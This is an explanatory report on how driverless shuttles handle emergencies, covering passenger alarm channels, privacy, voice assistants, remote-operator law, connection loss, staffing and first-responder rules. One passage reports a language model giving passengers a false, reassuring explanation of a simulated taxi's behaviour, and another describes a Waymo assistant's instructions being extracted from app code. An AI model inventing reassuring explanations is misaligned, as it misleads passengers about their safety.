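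### What passengers expect to use

The same 2024 survey by Mayas and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on which channels passengers would choose. In June 2024, 114 people answered an online questionnaire about a driverless shuttle in a quiet area with nobody outside to help. They imagined smelling smoke from a fire in the engine compartment while travelling alone, seeing an elderly passenger lose consciousness, and facing an armed robber. For each scenario, they rated how likely they were to use various channels, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). In each cell below, the first figure is for a device built into the shuttle and the second is for the passenger's own phone.

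| Response | Fire | Unconscious passenger | Robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call to the service centre | 4.18 / 4.13 | 4.09 / 4.21 | 2.96 / 3.28 |
| SOS button | 4.18 / 3.64 | 3.70 / 3.43 | 4.28 / 4.18 |
| Video call | 3.46 / 3.09 | 3.54 / 3.32 | 2.51 / 2.61 |
| Step-by-step guide | 3.18 / 2.97 | 2.96 / 2.84 | 1.89 / 1.98 |
| Chatbot | 2.11 / 2.02 | 2.20 / 2.04 | 1.86 / 1.94 |
| Written report | 2.11 / 2.18 | 2.02 / 1.99 | 2.11 / 2.18 |
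| Do nothing | 1.56 / 1.56 | 1.46 / 1.40 | 1.96 / 1.85 |

In a fire, respondents rated talking to a person and using an SOS button about equally. In a robbery, ratings for talking to a person were about a point lower, and the SOS button was rated highest. The type of emergency had a statistically significant effect on the ratings for voice calls, video calls, the guide and the SOS button, but not on those for chatbots or written reports, which were low in every emergency. Respondents disagreed most about calling during a robbery, where the standard deviation for voice calls on a built-in device was 1.53 points, compared with 0.96 in a fire.

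Women were more inclined than men to use voice and video calls, according to Mayas and colleagues' abstract, but the paper gives no figures for this difference. The sample of 59 women and 51 men also does not represent shuttle passengers well. The researchers recruited them through university mailing lists, their average age was 31, and nobody was older than 58. People imagining a robbery may also misjudge what they would do in a real one.

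The robbery results nevertheless suggest that most designs lack a discreet way to call for help. MOIA's red button is above the seat, so a passenger has to reach up in full view of an attacker, and the answer comes through the loudspeakers. Mayas and colleagues note that bus drivers already have hidden silent alarms, but that passengers would have trouble finding a hidden button. They suggest adding the SOS function to a phone app. A phone can also confirm the alarm to its owner alone, for instance by vibrating. But an app helps only passengers who have installed it, and a shuttle that accepts transit cards will carry many who haven't.

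### What passengers may learn about one another

Participants in Bolzmacher and colleagues' study generally welcomed information about the vehicle's condition and planned actions. Both men and women rejected displays of where other passengers get on or off, but women were more sensitive about their privacy and felt more vulnerable to this exposure. Women also more strongly preferred discreet security features that avoid confrontation. The researchers conclude that designers should treat sharing information about the vehicle separately from revealing information about its passengers.

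A shuttle on a fixed route can announce its stops without revealing where any passenger is going, because it serves the same stops whoever is on board. On an on-demand shuttle with two passengers, a screen showing "next stop: women's clinic" reveals one passenger's destination to the other. The screen could show only the next stop, and only when the shuttle is close to it, while each passenger sees their own arrival time on their phone. This gives a stalker less warning, though anyone on board can still see where a person gets off. The control centre should refuse to answer questions about another passenger's destination, however harmless the reason sounds.

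An emergency justifies disclosing more personal information, but not to everyone. Fire crews need to know how many people are inside and who can't walk. Other passengers need to know that someone needs help and how to give it, but not the person's name or medical history. A remote operator shouldn't ask about medication over the cabin loudspeaker, so the shuttle needs a handset or a way to transfer the call to the passenger's phone.

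EU law requires cabin cameras wherever a service relies on a remote operator, but it does not require anyone to watch them continuously. Constant monitoring might reveal smoke or a threat before anyone pressed a button. However, strangers would be watching passengers for the whole ride, and operators responsible for many shuttles would probably still miss a good deal. MOIA's brief checks at stops are a reasonable compromise if a call or a smoke detector also opens the video feed. A light beside the camera should show passengers when someone can see them, much like the symbol in a lift that stays lit while rescue staff may be listening.

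### Assistants that answer in ordinary language

Some questions that passengers used to ask the driver now go to language models, programs that learn to converse from large amounts of text. The Digibus partners tested a prototype voice assistant for frequently asked questions. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes a beta assistant built on Google's Gemini model. It can adjust the temperature, give journey information and answer general questions. Riders can ask it aloud to pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data. It works separately from the driving system and stays inactive until a rider engages it, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026).

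An earlier, unreleased version of Waymo's assistant could not stop the car. In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong published the assistant's standing instructions, which she had found in the code of Waymo's app. The assistant could change the temperature, lights and music and call Waymo's support staff, but it had to refer riders who needed an urgent stop to a button on the screen. If a rider just said "stop", it was to explain how to end the conversation. A separate rule covered safety concerns, so the response to a frightened rider depended on whether the model recognised an emergency from a word or two. Waymo has since added the spoken pull-over request, and other instructions may have changed too.

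On a shared bus, the word "stop" is even more ambiguous because people often use it for the place where they get off. Errors can also occur when a passenger is coughing, several are shouting at once, or the assistant is set to another language.

False answers are harder for passengers to notice. "Why have we stopped?" is probably the question they will ask most, and an assistant without driving data can't know the answer. The instructions that Wong published forbid the assistant from inventing missing information or reporting that the lights are on when the command has failed. This rule matters far more for a stop request, because a passenger who hears "We're stopping now" has little reason to reach for the button, even if the request never went through.

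A language model can give passengers a false explanation even when it has the car's driving data. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026), a language model explained to passengers why a simulated taxi was not doing what they had asked. It received the car's speed, its chosen action and its distances to traffic lights, pedestrian crossings and other vehicles. In one example, which the paper presents as a success, the model said the car was accelerating to merge smoothly with traffic. But the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car could not change lanes, so there was nothing to merge into. The model was also told to sound friendly and reassuring, which is the wrong tone for an emergency such as smoke in the cabin.

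A short list of fixed messages, triggered directly by the ADS or the control centre, is safer than free conversation for explaining why the shuttle has stopped. The assistant can translate these messages or repeat them more slowly. If no message is available, it should connect the passenger to a person.

### Experiments with spoken instructions

Braoui and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify what passengers wanted. It sorted 33 requests, some direct and some indirect, into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" and "stop", and got 32 right. The one error was a request to stop that it classified as "drive more carefully". The set included only 11 stop requests, so the true rate of missed stop requests could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 41%.

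The system always repeats its interpretation and waits for the passenger to confirm it before acting. This would have caught the error, but a shuttle at 20 km/h travels another 22 metres during a four-second exchange. A passenger who has collapsed also cannot confirm the interpretation.

In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) gave a model more direct influence over the car's path. They took 849 scenes recorded on real roads, added instructions of the kind a taxi passenger might give, and measured how far the model's predicted path was from the human driver's. With instructions, the average error fell by 98.7%, but almost all of the drop came from roughly twenty scenes in which the model without instructions had predicted absurd paths. When the researchers excluded those scenes, the best-worded instruction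 for each scene reduced the error by 5.1%, while the worst-worded one increased it by 8%.

Instructions of up to four words made the predictions about 11% worse, while those of nine to twelve words made them 1% better. This is a problem in emergencies, when frightened people rarely speak in long sentences. The researchers also describe an "always-act" bias, meaning that the model produces a path even when the instruction is unsafe or impossible. Each scene took about 20 minutes to process, and annotators wrote the instructions afterwards, when nobody was in the car. The model was small and dated, and newer ones would probably interpret short commands better, but the experiment still shows how much can depend on wording when language directly shapes the path.

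In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model interpret the instruction and write a script, while separate, conventional planning programs work out the path and control the car. This separation lets an investigator trace how an instruction led to a movement. For a stop request, the script can be just the signal that the button sends.

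### Letting an assistant accept a stop request

The argument for stop buttons also supports accepting spoken stop requests. Even a chance of about 1% that the emergency is real can justify stopping, and the chance is well above that when a passenger has opened the assistant and tells it to stop the vehicle. Directing the passenger to a button instead, as Waymo's earlier instructions did, wastes seconds and may be useless if they can't reach it.

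A microphone that listened all the time would make the shuttle keep braking for people discussing where to get off, and needless braking can injure them, as it did in Columbus. If people in the cabin say "stop" five times an hour, and one use of the word in a thousand hours signals an emergency, then only one in 5,000 is real, or 0.02%, far below the threshold. Constant listening also conflicts with privacy. According to the scripted answer for Waymo's riders in the instructions that Wong published, the microphones are on only during calls to support and conversations with the assistant.

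A distinctive phrase, such as "emergency stop", would avoid most false alarms. A small recogniser inside the shuttle could detect it without storing or transmitting any sound and would work without a mobile connection. Passengers might still object to a microphone that is always on, and the phrase is useless to anyone who doesn't know it. A transport operator could reasonably leave out voice recognition if every seat has a button within easy reach.

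On balance, an assistant should accept stop requests, but only as an addition to the button. It should pass a clear request straight to the ADS without asking for confirmation. If the meaning is uncertain, it can ask once and treat three seconds of silence as a yes. An attacker could answer "no" on a victim's behalf, so the assistant must not be able to cancel or delay a request made with the button. It should wait for the ADS to acknowledge a request before announcing that the shuttle is stopping, and direct the passenger to the button in the meantime.

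An assistant that accepts a stop request only has to pass it on and open a line to the control centre. The low ratings for chatbots in the survey by Mayas and colleagues do not count against such an assistant, because respondents were rating automated guidance through an emergency.

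## What control-centre staff can instruct the vehicle to do

The call has connected, and a remote operator sees eight people in a hazy cabin. A bus driver would now brake, steer to the kerb and open the doors. The remote operator can instruct the ADS to do some of this, but European law does not allow the operator to steer.

### Watching, advising, instructing and driving

Control-centre staff can support a vehicle in four ways, which differ in who decides and who controls the movement.

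| Kind of support | What the staff member does | Who steers and brakes | In the smoke case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Follows the vehicle's position, condition and cameras | The ADS | Notices the haze and speaks to the passengers |
| Advising | Supplies information that the ADS lacks | The ADS, which decides what to do with it | Marks a grey patch on the road as smoke, not a wall |
| Instructing | Orders a stop, approves a manoeuvre or changes the route | The ADS, which works out the path | Asks the shuttle to creep to the kerb |
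| Driving | Controls speed and direction continuously | The staff member | Steers to the kerb with a wheel and pedals |

Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC, 2024) distinguishes between remote driving, remote assistance and remote monitoring, and warns that remote operation can create new risks. Its remote assistance category covers both advice and instructions, which are hard to separate. An operator who labels an object as a plastic bag gives no order, but the vehicle may drive over the object as a result. Because wrong advice can do as much harm as a wrong instruction, the control centre should require the same login and keep the same records for both.

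Driving the shuttle remotely is the most demanding form of control for staff. Tener and Lanir (2025) explain in *Guiding, not Driving* that remote drivers can't feel acceleration or slopes, have trouble judging speed and distance, and see everything with a delay. They nevertheless found that most existing systems for remote operation rely on remote driving.

### Who drives under European law

Under the European Commission's regulation, the remote operator "shall not drive" and the ADS keeps the whole driving task. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing destinations or stops. The operator can confirm a proposed manoeuvre or ask for a short crawl only when the vehicle is at a standstill. While the vehicle is moving, the operator can still request a minimal risk manoeuvre or change the route, but can't pick a gap in the traffic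 or tell the shuttle to overtake.

If planning manoeuvres is part of the driving task, an operator who approves a manoeuvre under this definition seems to be doing part of the driving. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment reworded the definition of these tactical decisions to expressly include whether to overtake or change lanes, but left the operator's role unchanged.

The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding document, distinguishes an instruction from a command. The automated driving system (ADS) has to take an instruction into account, but it must carry it out safely and remains responsible for the manoeuvre. The same applies when the operator approves a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed. An instruction can therefore override the ADS's plan without making the operator the driver. On this reading, the ADS must also be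 able to refuse an instruction, because it can't be responsible for a manoeuvre it has no power to decline.

French law requires the remote operator to be authorised and hold a driving licence for the vehicle's category. The supervisor, who checks that operators follow procedures, would need the same authorisation to order a stop. But not every remote action counts as an intervention. According to the ministry, telling a shuttle to turn off because of a hazard ahead is an intervention, while skipping a stop that nobody has requested is a commercial decision. Talking to passengers is not an intervention either, so a colleague without a licence could answer the call about smoke.

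The ministry suggests dividing such work so that one person handles whatever a driver would need to know and do within the second or so it takes to react to danger, because two people might make inconsistent decisions. It concludes that somebody else can talk to the passengers. This is doubtful in the smoke case, where a passenger's answer about where the smoke is coming from determines whether the shuttle should move. The person who chooses the manoeuvre should hear that answer directly.

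A French decree on urban shuttles, still a draft in January 2024, would also let the operator suppress a passenger's stop request. According to the ministry, the shuttle stops immediately if it is at a station or leaving one. Elsewhere it stops as soon as a minimal risk manoeuvre is possible, and at most 30 seconds after the press, unless the operator acknowledges the request first. Like the rule for trains, this has the advantage that the vehicle stops if nobody responds. But the shuttle may drive on for 30 seconds, ten more than the limit suggested earlier, and an operator who acknowledges the request too hastily cancels the stop instead of postponing it.

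Germany calls the remote role "technical supervision". *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss et al., 2025) derives the role's tasks from German and EU legislation. The supervisor may switch the ADS on or off, restart it, approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle offers or propose a different one. They also assess the vehicle's condition, speak with the occupants, open the doors and have the vehicle removed from the road. Withholding approval counts as a refusal, and the vehicle stays where it is. German law prohibited remote driving when the paper was written, but a separate ordinance has allowed it on public roads, under conditions, since 1 December 2025.

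This comparison covers only staff tasks, and passengers appear in it only as people who contact the supervisor or whom the supervisor contacts. It therefore doesn't show whether German law gives passengers their own stop control. A shuttle with EU type-approval must have a passenger stop control in any case.

### One intervention from request to movement

Tener and Lanir's design for a control-centre workstation shows how an operator might respond if the smoke-filled shuttle stopped in its lane beside a row of parked cars, 15 metres short of the nearest free stretch of kerb.

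Software ranks the shuttle's request in a queue by features such as urgency and vehicle type, then assigns it to a suitable operator. The operator starts without knowing what has happened so far, so the screen shows the traffic rules for that stretch of road, any warnings about conditions ahead, and whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control.

The operator then looks at the cabin and the road. Turning or zooming a camera that the ADS also uses may distort the system's view of the surroundings. The French Ministry for Transportation suggests either allowing this only while the vehicle is stopped, with the camera returned to its normal position before the vehicle moves, or giving the operator separate cameras. Separate cameras are better for a shuttle, because the operator may need to look around while the shuttle is still searching for a place to stop.

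The operator then chooses a command from a menu on a tablet. If the road is blocked, the menu suggests commands such as "Bypass from Left" and "Reroute", and another tab lists all the commands. The operator can also plot a path on a map or mark an object as static, moving or free space. The suggestions depend on the vehicle usually being able to identify why it has stopped. If there is smoke in the cabin, the ADS may detect only that somebody pressed a button, so the suggested commands could be useless. A shuttle therefore needs a fixed set of emergency choices, including "stay here" and "creep to the kerb", that appears after every stop request.

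If the operator instructs the shuttle to move to the kerb, the ADS checks that the doors are shut, the path is clear, and the brakes and steering work well enough. At 6 km/h the move takes nine seconds. If a passenger has already opened a door, the ADS should refuse and give the specific reason, because the operator can act on "front door open" more easily than on "manoeuvre not possible". If the ADS accepts the instruction, the operator watches until the shuttle has stopped again.

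If the operator takes eight seconds to look and choose, moving the shuttle to the kerb keeps passengers in the smoke for about 17 more seconds. That is reasonable for a faint smell, because the wheelchair user gets a kerb for the ramp. In thick smoke, the operator should leave the shuttle where it is so that people can get out at once. Once they start leaving, the shuttle can no longer move to the kerb.

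### How experienced operators judged the commands

Tener and Lanir tested their interface with 14 people. Twelve had extensive experience of operating uncrewed ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and two had helped develop such systems. In video sessions averaging 90 minutes, they thought aloud as they clicked through a 175-screen prototype. They had to deal with police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic and a static obstacle, trying different commands for each.

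All but one participant thought guiding a vehicle with such commands was realistic and desirable, although four of them said it depended on the situation. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. At the busy junction, four participants preferred a steering wheel and pedals. One said she wanted the vehicle to respond immediately, and wanted to be able to change her mind if, say, a motorcycle appeared.

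The participants also rated the prototype on a standard usability questionnaire, where 1 is the best score and 7 the worst. The benchmarks are averages from 21 earlier studies of other systems.

| Measure | Prototype | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| Usefulness | 2.36 | 2.80 |
| Quality of information | 3.46 | 3.02 |
| Quality of the interface | 2.71 | 2.49 |

With 14 participants, the margin of error on the overall score is about 0.7 points either way, so the prototype could be somewhat better or worse than the average system. The comments are more informative. Five participants wanted the "Progress Slowly" command refined, and one asked whether the vehicle would move a fixed distance or slide and stop. If the shuttle has a ramp out or people beside it, an operator who guesses wrong could injure someone. A command such as "forward two metres, then stop" would remove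 the ambiguity.

Three participants warned that operators may focus so closely on the video that they miss a warning at the edge of the screen. The cabin picture should therefore open in the middle of the screen after a stop request. Three others worried that operators might treat the work as a game because the view from behind the vehicle is familiar from driving games.

The study can't show how well commands work in an emergency. Nobody in the three scenarios was ill or in danger, and the prototype used still images and mostly lacked error handling. Tener and Lanir also didn't compare the time operators needed with the time a remote driver would take.

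### When the operator should outrank the vehicle

Tener and Lanir would let the operator overrule the vehicle when a "logical constraint" stops it, but not when a physical obstacle does. If an animal blocks the road and a solid line keeps the vehicle from going round it, the operator should be able to authorise crossing the line. If there is a wall or a deep puddle ahead, the vehicle should not drive on, even if the operator orders it to.

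Crossing the line is mainly a legal problem. EU rules require the automated driving system to obey the country's traffic rules, and an operator's permission doesn't suspend them. National law would need an exception for this. Tener and Lanir also ask who would be liable if the vehicle then had an accident. Wolf and colleagues leave liability out of their framework.

The division between logical and physical constraints is harder to apply when the sensors may be wrong. Tener and Lanir count a shadow misidentified as an object among the logical constraints. But the vehicle needs help because it cannot distinguish the shadow from an object, so the operator has to decide whether the constraint is logical or physical. A laser scanner can register dense smoke drifting across the road as a solid object, and the operator may correctly mark it as smoke without noticing a person crouching behind it.

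Low speed makes such mistakes less dangerous. At 6 km/h, a shuttle braking at 2.4 m/s² stops in about 60 centimetres. At this speed, the system could let the operator overrule one reported obstacle for one manoeuvre, while a contact sensor on the bumper could still stop the shuttle. The sensor would not protect someone lying on the road below bumper height, so the operator would also need a camera view of the ground immediately ahead.

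The ban on driving into real obstacles should have an exception for level crossings. If a train is coming and a plastic barrier blocks the way, pushing through it at walking pace is much better than waiting. The exception should cover objects, never people, and the operator should have to confirm that the shuttle is on the rails.

### The fleet manager and the remote operator

Wolf and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and EasyMile, divide control-centre work between two roles. The fleet manager watches all the vehicles, adjusts routes and schedules, and makes sure batteries are charged. The remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier research that one person can't support a single vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because building a picture of the situation takes too much attention. Field staff prepare vehicles before service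 and go out to those that nobody can help remotely.

The framework draws on published research, visits to two locations where safety drivers work, and regular meetings of experts from several parts of the industry. It describes a shuttle's day of operation. The remote operator connects to the shuttle, activates the ADS and authorises it to set off, then monitors it for a while before disconnecting. In normal service, the shuttle drives without remote monitoring. If it has to make a minimal risk manoeuvre, it calls the operator, who can let it continue, specify another manoeuvre, or switch off the ADS and leave the vehicle to the field staff.

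Emergencies go mainly to the fleet manager, who answers emergency calls from inside or outside the shuttle, contacts the emergency services and takes measures such as switching on the hazard lamps. The fleet manager later helps the crews on site, arranges a replacement vehicle and documents the incident. In an evacuation, both the fleet manager and the remote operator should be able to open and close the doors.

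In the smoke case, this arrangement connects the passengers to the fleet manager, who knows least about their shuttle. If the shuttle has to move, the fleet manager must call in a remote operator and explain the situation. A 15-second explanation would nearly double the 17 seconds estimated above. It would be quicker for the stop request to alert both at once, so that the remote operator can speak to the passengers and instruct the shuttle while the fleet manager calls the fire service.

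Wolf and colleagues also consider letting the fleet manager halt a vehicle, because this takes little time, but they aren't sure that someone watching a whole fleet would know enough about the situation. Any passenger may stop a slow shuttle but few people may set it moving, so the fleet manager should be able to halt it and leave the restart to the remote operator.

The framework assumes that the vehicle always completes a minimal risk manoeuvre safely. Wolf and colleagues point out that the centre would otherwise need an emergency stop that overrides the ADS. They have not yet tested the framework in service.

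### Delay and lost connection

A remote driver reacts to video that is already out of date. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the driver takes one second to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the shuttle, a shuttle at 20 km/h travels 7.8 metres before it responds, and one at 40 km/h travels 15.6 metres. The delay matters less when staff send instructions instead of driving remotely, because the ADS reacts to traffic by itself.

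Delay can still make an instruction unsafe. On a weak connection, an operator might approve a move from a picture that is three seconds old, when a passenger has since put an arm out of the window. The ADS may not detect the arm. Each instruction should therefore carry the time of the picture it was based on, and the vehicle should reject a move if that picture is more than about a second old, but it should accept a stop instruction whatever the picture's age.

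The French ministry treats a connection failure that prevents the operator from doing their job as a serious failure that requires a safety action. It doesn't specify the action, and stopping immediately can be a poor choice. Suppose a shuttle enters a 200-metre stretch without mobile coverage and stops after ten seconds without a connection. It is then about 55 metres into the dead zone, where no operator can speak to the passengers or instruct the shuttle. Driving through would take 36 seconds. Unless a passenger asks to stop, a shuttle should cross short dead zones that the transport operator has mapped in advance. It should also use two mobile networks where possible.

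If the control centre itself fails, every shuttle loses its connection at once, and stopping them all where they are could block a whole district. Continuing to the next stop and waiting there would be better, provided that each shuttle's ADS is working and its passengers can still stop it and get out. The EU's approval procedure requires manufacturers to consider what happens when the remote operator is absent and when the connection is lost, and to test situations in which the operator overrides the ADS.

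### Staffing and many vehicles at once

Wolf and colleagues give no number of vehicles per operator. They write that the number depends on the size of the fleet, how often vehicles stop for help and how much work each case takes. They leave the required response time to practical tests.

A simple formula shows what matters. If each vehicle asks for help *r* times an hour, each case takes *m* minutes and operators should be busy for a share *u* of their time, one operator can look after

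*n* = 60*u*/(*rm*)

vehicles. With one request every two hours, four minutes per case and operators busy half the time, the result is 15. If the operator has to watch every manoeuvre to the end and a case takes eight minutes, it falls to between seven and eight. These inputs are invented, but the difference explains why Tener and Lanir are unsure that commands save time. They suggest that an operator might help a second vehicle while the first carries out its instruction. That could work for a shuttle passing a parked van, but an operator dealing with smoke should have no other vehicle to look after.

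The number of requests may not fall as vehicles gain experience. In August 2026, Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities, and its cars kept meeting unexpected situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Averages are also a poor guide to failures that affect many vehicles at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. Spooky (2026) reports in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The source is a curiosities website, though it cites the city's traffic police for the time and scale of the failure. It does not establish the cause or how many people were working in the control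 centre.

If 100 vehicles request help at the same time and five operators spend four minutes on each, the last passengers wait 76 minutes for an operator. Sorting by urgency helps only if the requests differ. When every vehicle reports the same fault, a passenger's stop request or emergency call may be the only sign that one vehicle is full of smoke, so it should move that vehicle to the front of the queue.

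Control-centre staff cannot fix some failures remotely. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the fleet manager should prevent this by sending vehicles to recharge in time. Once the batteries are empty, only field staff can move the vehicles, so the transport operator has to plan for enough field staff as well as control-centre staff.

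Training operators matters as much as having enough of them. The French licence requirement ensures that they know traffic rules and have driven a comparable vehicle, but a driving test doesn't cover interpreting a camera image obscured by smoke or questioning frightened passengers. Operators need to practise these tasks, as well as what to do when the vehicle rejects an instruction.

### What the UN rules leave undefined

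In April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, asked the UN experts to define the remote functions that the draft of UN Regulation 185 mentions but does not define, and to specify which kinds of remote support the regulation covers (*Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, WMG, 2026). The group offered definitions developed alongside ISO 26361, a forthcoming international standard.

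The experts who drafted the regulation had not agreed on definitions. A later proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would instead explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both refer to cases in which the ADS needs support with tactical decisions but still performs the entire driving task. The EU definition contains the same tension, which the proposal does not resolve.

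Wolf and colleagues use "remote intervention" to mean overriding the vehicle without cooperating with it, for instance by halting it or sounding its horn. In French law, the term covers instructions, approvals and changes of route. A transport operator that buys a shuttle with "remote intervention" should therefore ask for a list of the instructions it accepts, because the term doesn't specify whether staff can stop the shuttle or only respond to its requests.

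In October 2026 Britain suggested first agreeing on categories and definitions, in a supplement without new requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, new requirements might follow for what the ADS must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The lack of such requirements is the more urgent gap for passengers, since a shuttle may stop, request help and get no answer. The regulation could take effect before the experts have settled either the definitions or the requirements.

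The United States is also at an early stage. NHTSA plans voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance, and is collecting comments until at least 31 July 2027. For now, manufacturers under either system can largely decide how long a stopped shuttle waits for an operator and what it does if none responds.

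## Instructions from police, firefighters and others outside the vehicle

The first person to reach the smoke-filled shuttle may be a passer-by, a police officer or a firefighter. On a conventional bus, they would wave at the driver or knock on the window. When there is no driver, they can either give a signal the ADS recognises or contact someone who can act for the vehicle.

### Signals to the vehicle and calls to the control centre

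To follow a hand signal, the ADS has to notice the person, recognise them as a road safety agent, identify the gesture, decide whether it is meant for this vehicle or the one behind, and find a safe way to comply. With an invented success rate of 95% for each step, and assuming independent errors, it would follow only about 77% of signals. An order to stop is the easiest to follow, because a person standing in the road with a raised hand is a reason to stop whether or not they are an officer. A signal to proceed through a red light is much harder, because the ADS must identify it reliably enough to justify breaking an ordinary traffic rule.

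An Austin police leader complained that Waymo's cars often fail to respond to officers' gestures, although the company had led emergency crews to expect otherwise, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a pattern of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA cited multiple instances but gave no rate. Its administrator called this a "functional insufficiency" and asked developers for solutions by the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

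A call takes longer than a gesture, but the caller can explain which side street to use or why the shuttle must not move. A call also needs a working connection. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left more than 60 Waymo cars standing in the streets until people moved them. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, speculates that if the power cut also took down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote assistance. A blackout also puts out the traffic lights, so police start directing traffic by hand when a call may not get through. A shuttle therefore needs to recognise at least the basic hand signals, however good its control centre is.

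### The UN guidance on road safety agents

In April 2026, Britain proposed wording on road safety agents for the guidance that will accompany the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the automated driving system (ADS) needs strategies to detect and respond to these agents' instructions, which may come through lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or messages on a police car's light bar. The summary does not mention hand signals. It gives six examples of instructions, each requiring a different response from a shuttle.

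| Instruction | What the shuttle has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | Stop at the roadside | The nearest free kerb may be well past the officer |
| Give way | Slow down or stop so that a fire engine can pass | On a narrow street, a stopped shuttle blocks the fire engine |
| Stop after a collision | Stay where it is | The ADS may not notice a slight collision |
| Move out of the way | Set off again, perhaps from an awkward position | An open door or a person beside the vehicle prevents it |
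| Avoid a road | Change its route | A shuttle on a fixed route may have no approved alternative |
| Do not overtake | Stay behind, for example, a police car leading traffic past a crash | The ADS has to know when the order ends |

Under the proposed guidance, manufacturers could handle some of this without software by having the vehicle hand over to a fallback user, letting a remote operator intervene, or permitting the road safety agent to drive. A shuttle without a driver's seat has no fallback user, and an officer cannot drive it without manual controls. On most shuttles, remote intervention is therefore the only alternative to having the vehicle recognise the signal itself. The guidance adds no obligations to those in the regulation, and governments have yet to adopt it.

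### A blocked ambulance and the Texas rules

After a mass shooting in Austin early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what happened next. A woman shouted at the car to go, and a man suggested getting into it. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone, which is the procedure in Waymo's training guide. He could get in about 30 seconds later, then needed almost another minute, in contact with Waymo's staff, to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage.

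Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the blockage had no serious consequences. The episode was one of many that drew complaints about the cars. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) counts 172 incidents reported to the city since July 2024. The city classed about a third of them as safety issues. The count covers only what residents and city departments reported, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate per trip.

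Texas passed its law on commercial driverless vehicles in 2025, before the shooting, but began enforcing it only afterwards. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the enforcement on 2 June. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders. Companies must obtain state authorisation, fit a device that records data for retrieval after a collision, and file a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with their vehicles.

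The plans may be hard to use at the scene. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies, including MOIA. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told TTNews that firefighters with a four-minute response time will not look up the vehicle, its platform and its company on the way. He wants one standard procedure for immobilising any driverless vehicle, opening it and contacting its staff.

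The law also leaves the state little power over lesser problems. According to Texas DMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026), the department may act against a company only if a vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, which includes creating a substantial risk of death. Blocking an ambulance might meet that test, but a shuttle that blocks a junction until police divert traffic around it probably would not. None of the six company duties listed in the information sheet sets a deadline for answering the police.

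### California's deadlines

Since 1 July 2026, California has required manufacturers of vehicles without a human operator on board to run a free telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, *California § 38751* (2024). The person who answers must know the situation of every vehicle the manufacturer has on the road and be able to immobilise it, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets officials beside it reach a remote operator within 30 seconds.

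The statute counts dispatchers as emergency officials. If a passenger in the smoke-filled shuttle phones the emergency services directly, the dispatcher can call the control centre and have the shuttle immobilised before the fire engine sets off. But the statute entitles only officials to an answer within 30 seconds, not passengers or a bystander who sees flames under the floor.

Waymo seems to have met a deadline of this kind in Austin, where the officer could get into the car about half a minute after scanning the code. Moving the car took longer than reaching someone. A better law might therefore also limit the time between an official's first contact and when the vehicle starts to clear the way, unless it has broken down.

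The 30-second limit will be hardest to meet in large emergencies. In March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, or at least 43 vehicles each, according to Axios. A separate team in the United States handles calls from police and other events on the street. This staffing is ample for one blocked ambulance, but dozens of officers may call at once after a blackout.

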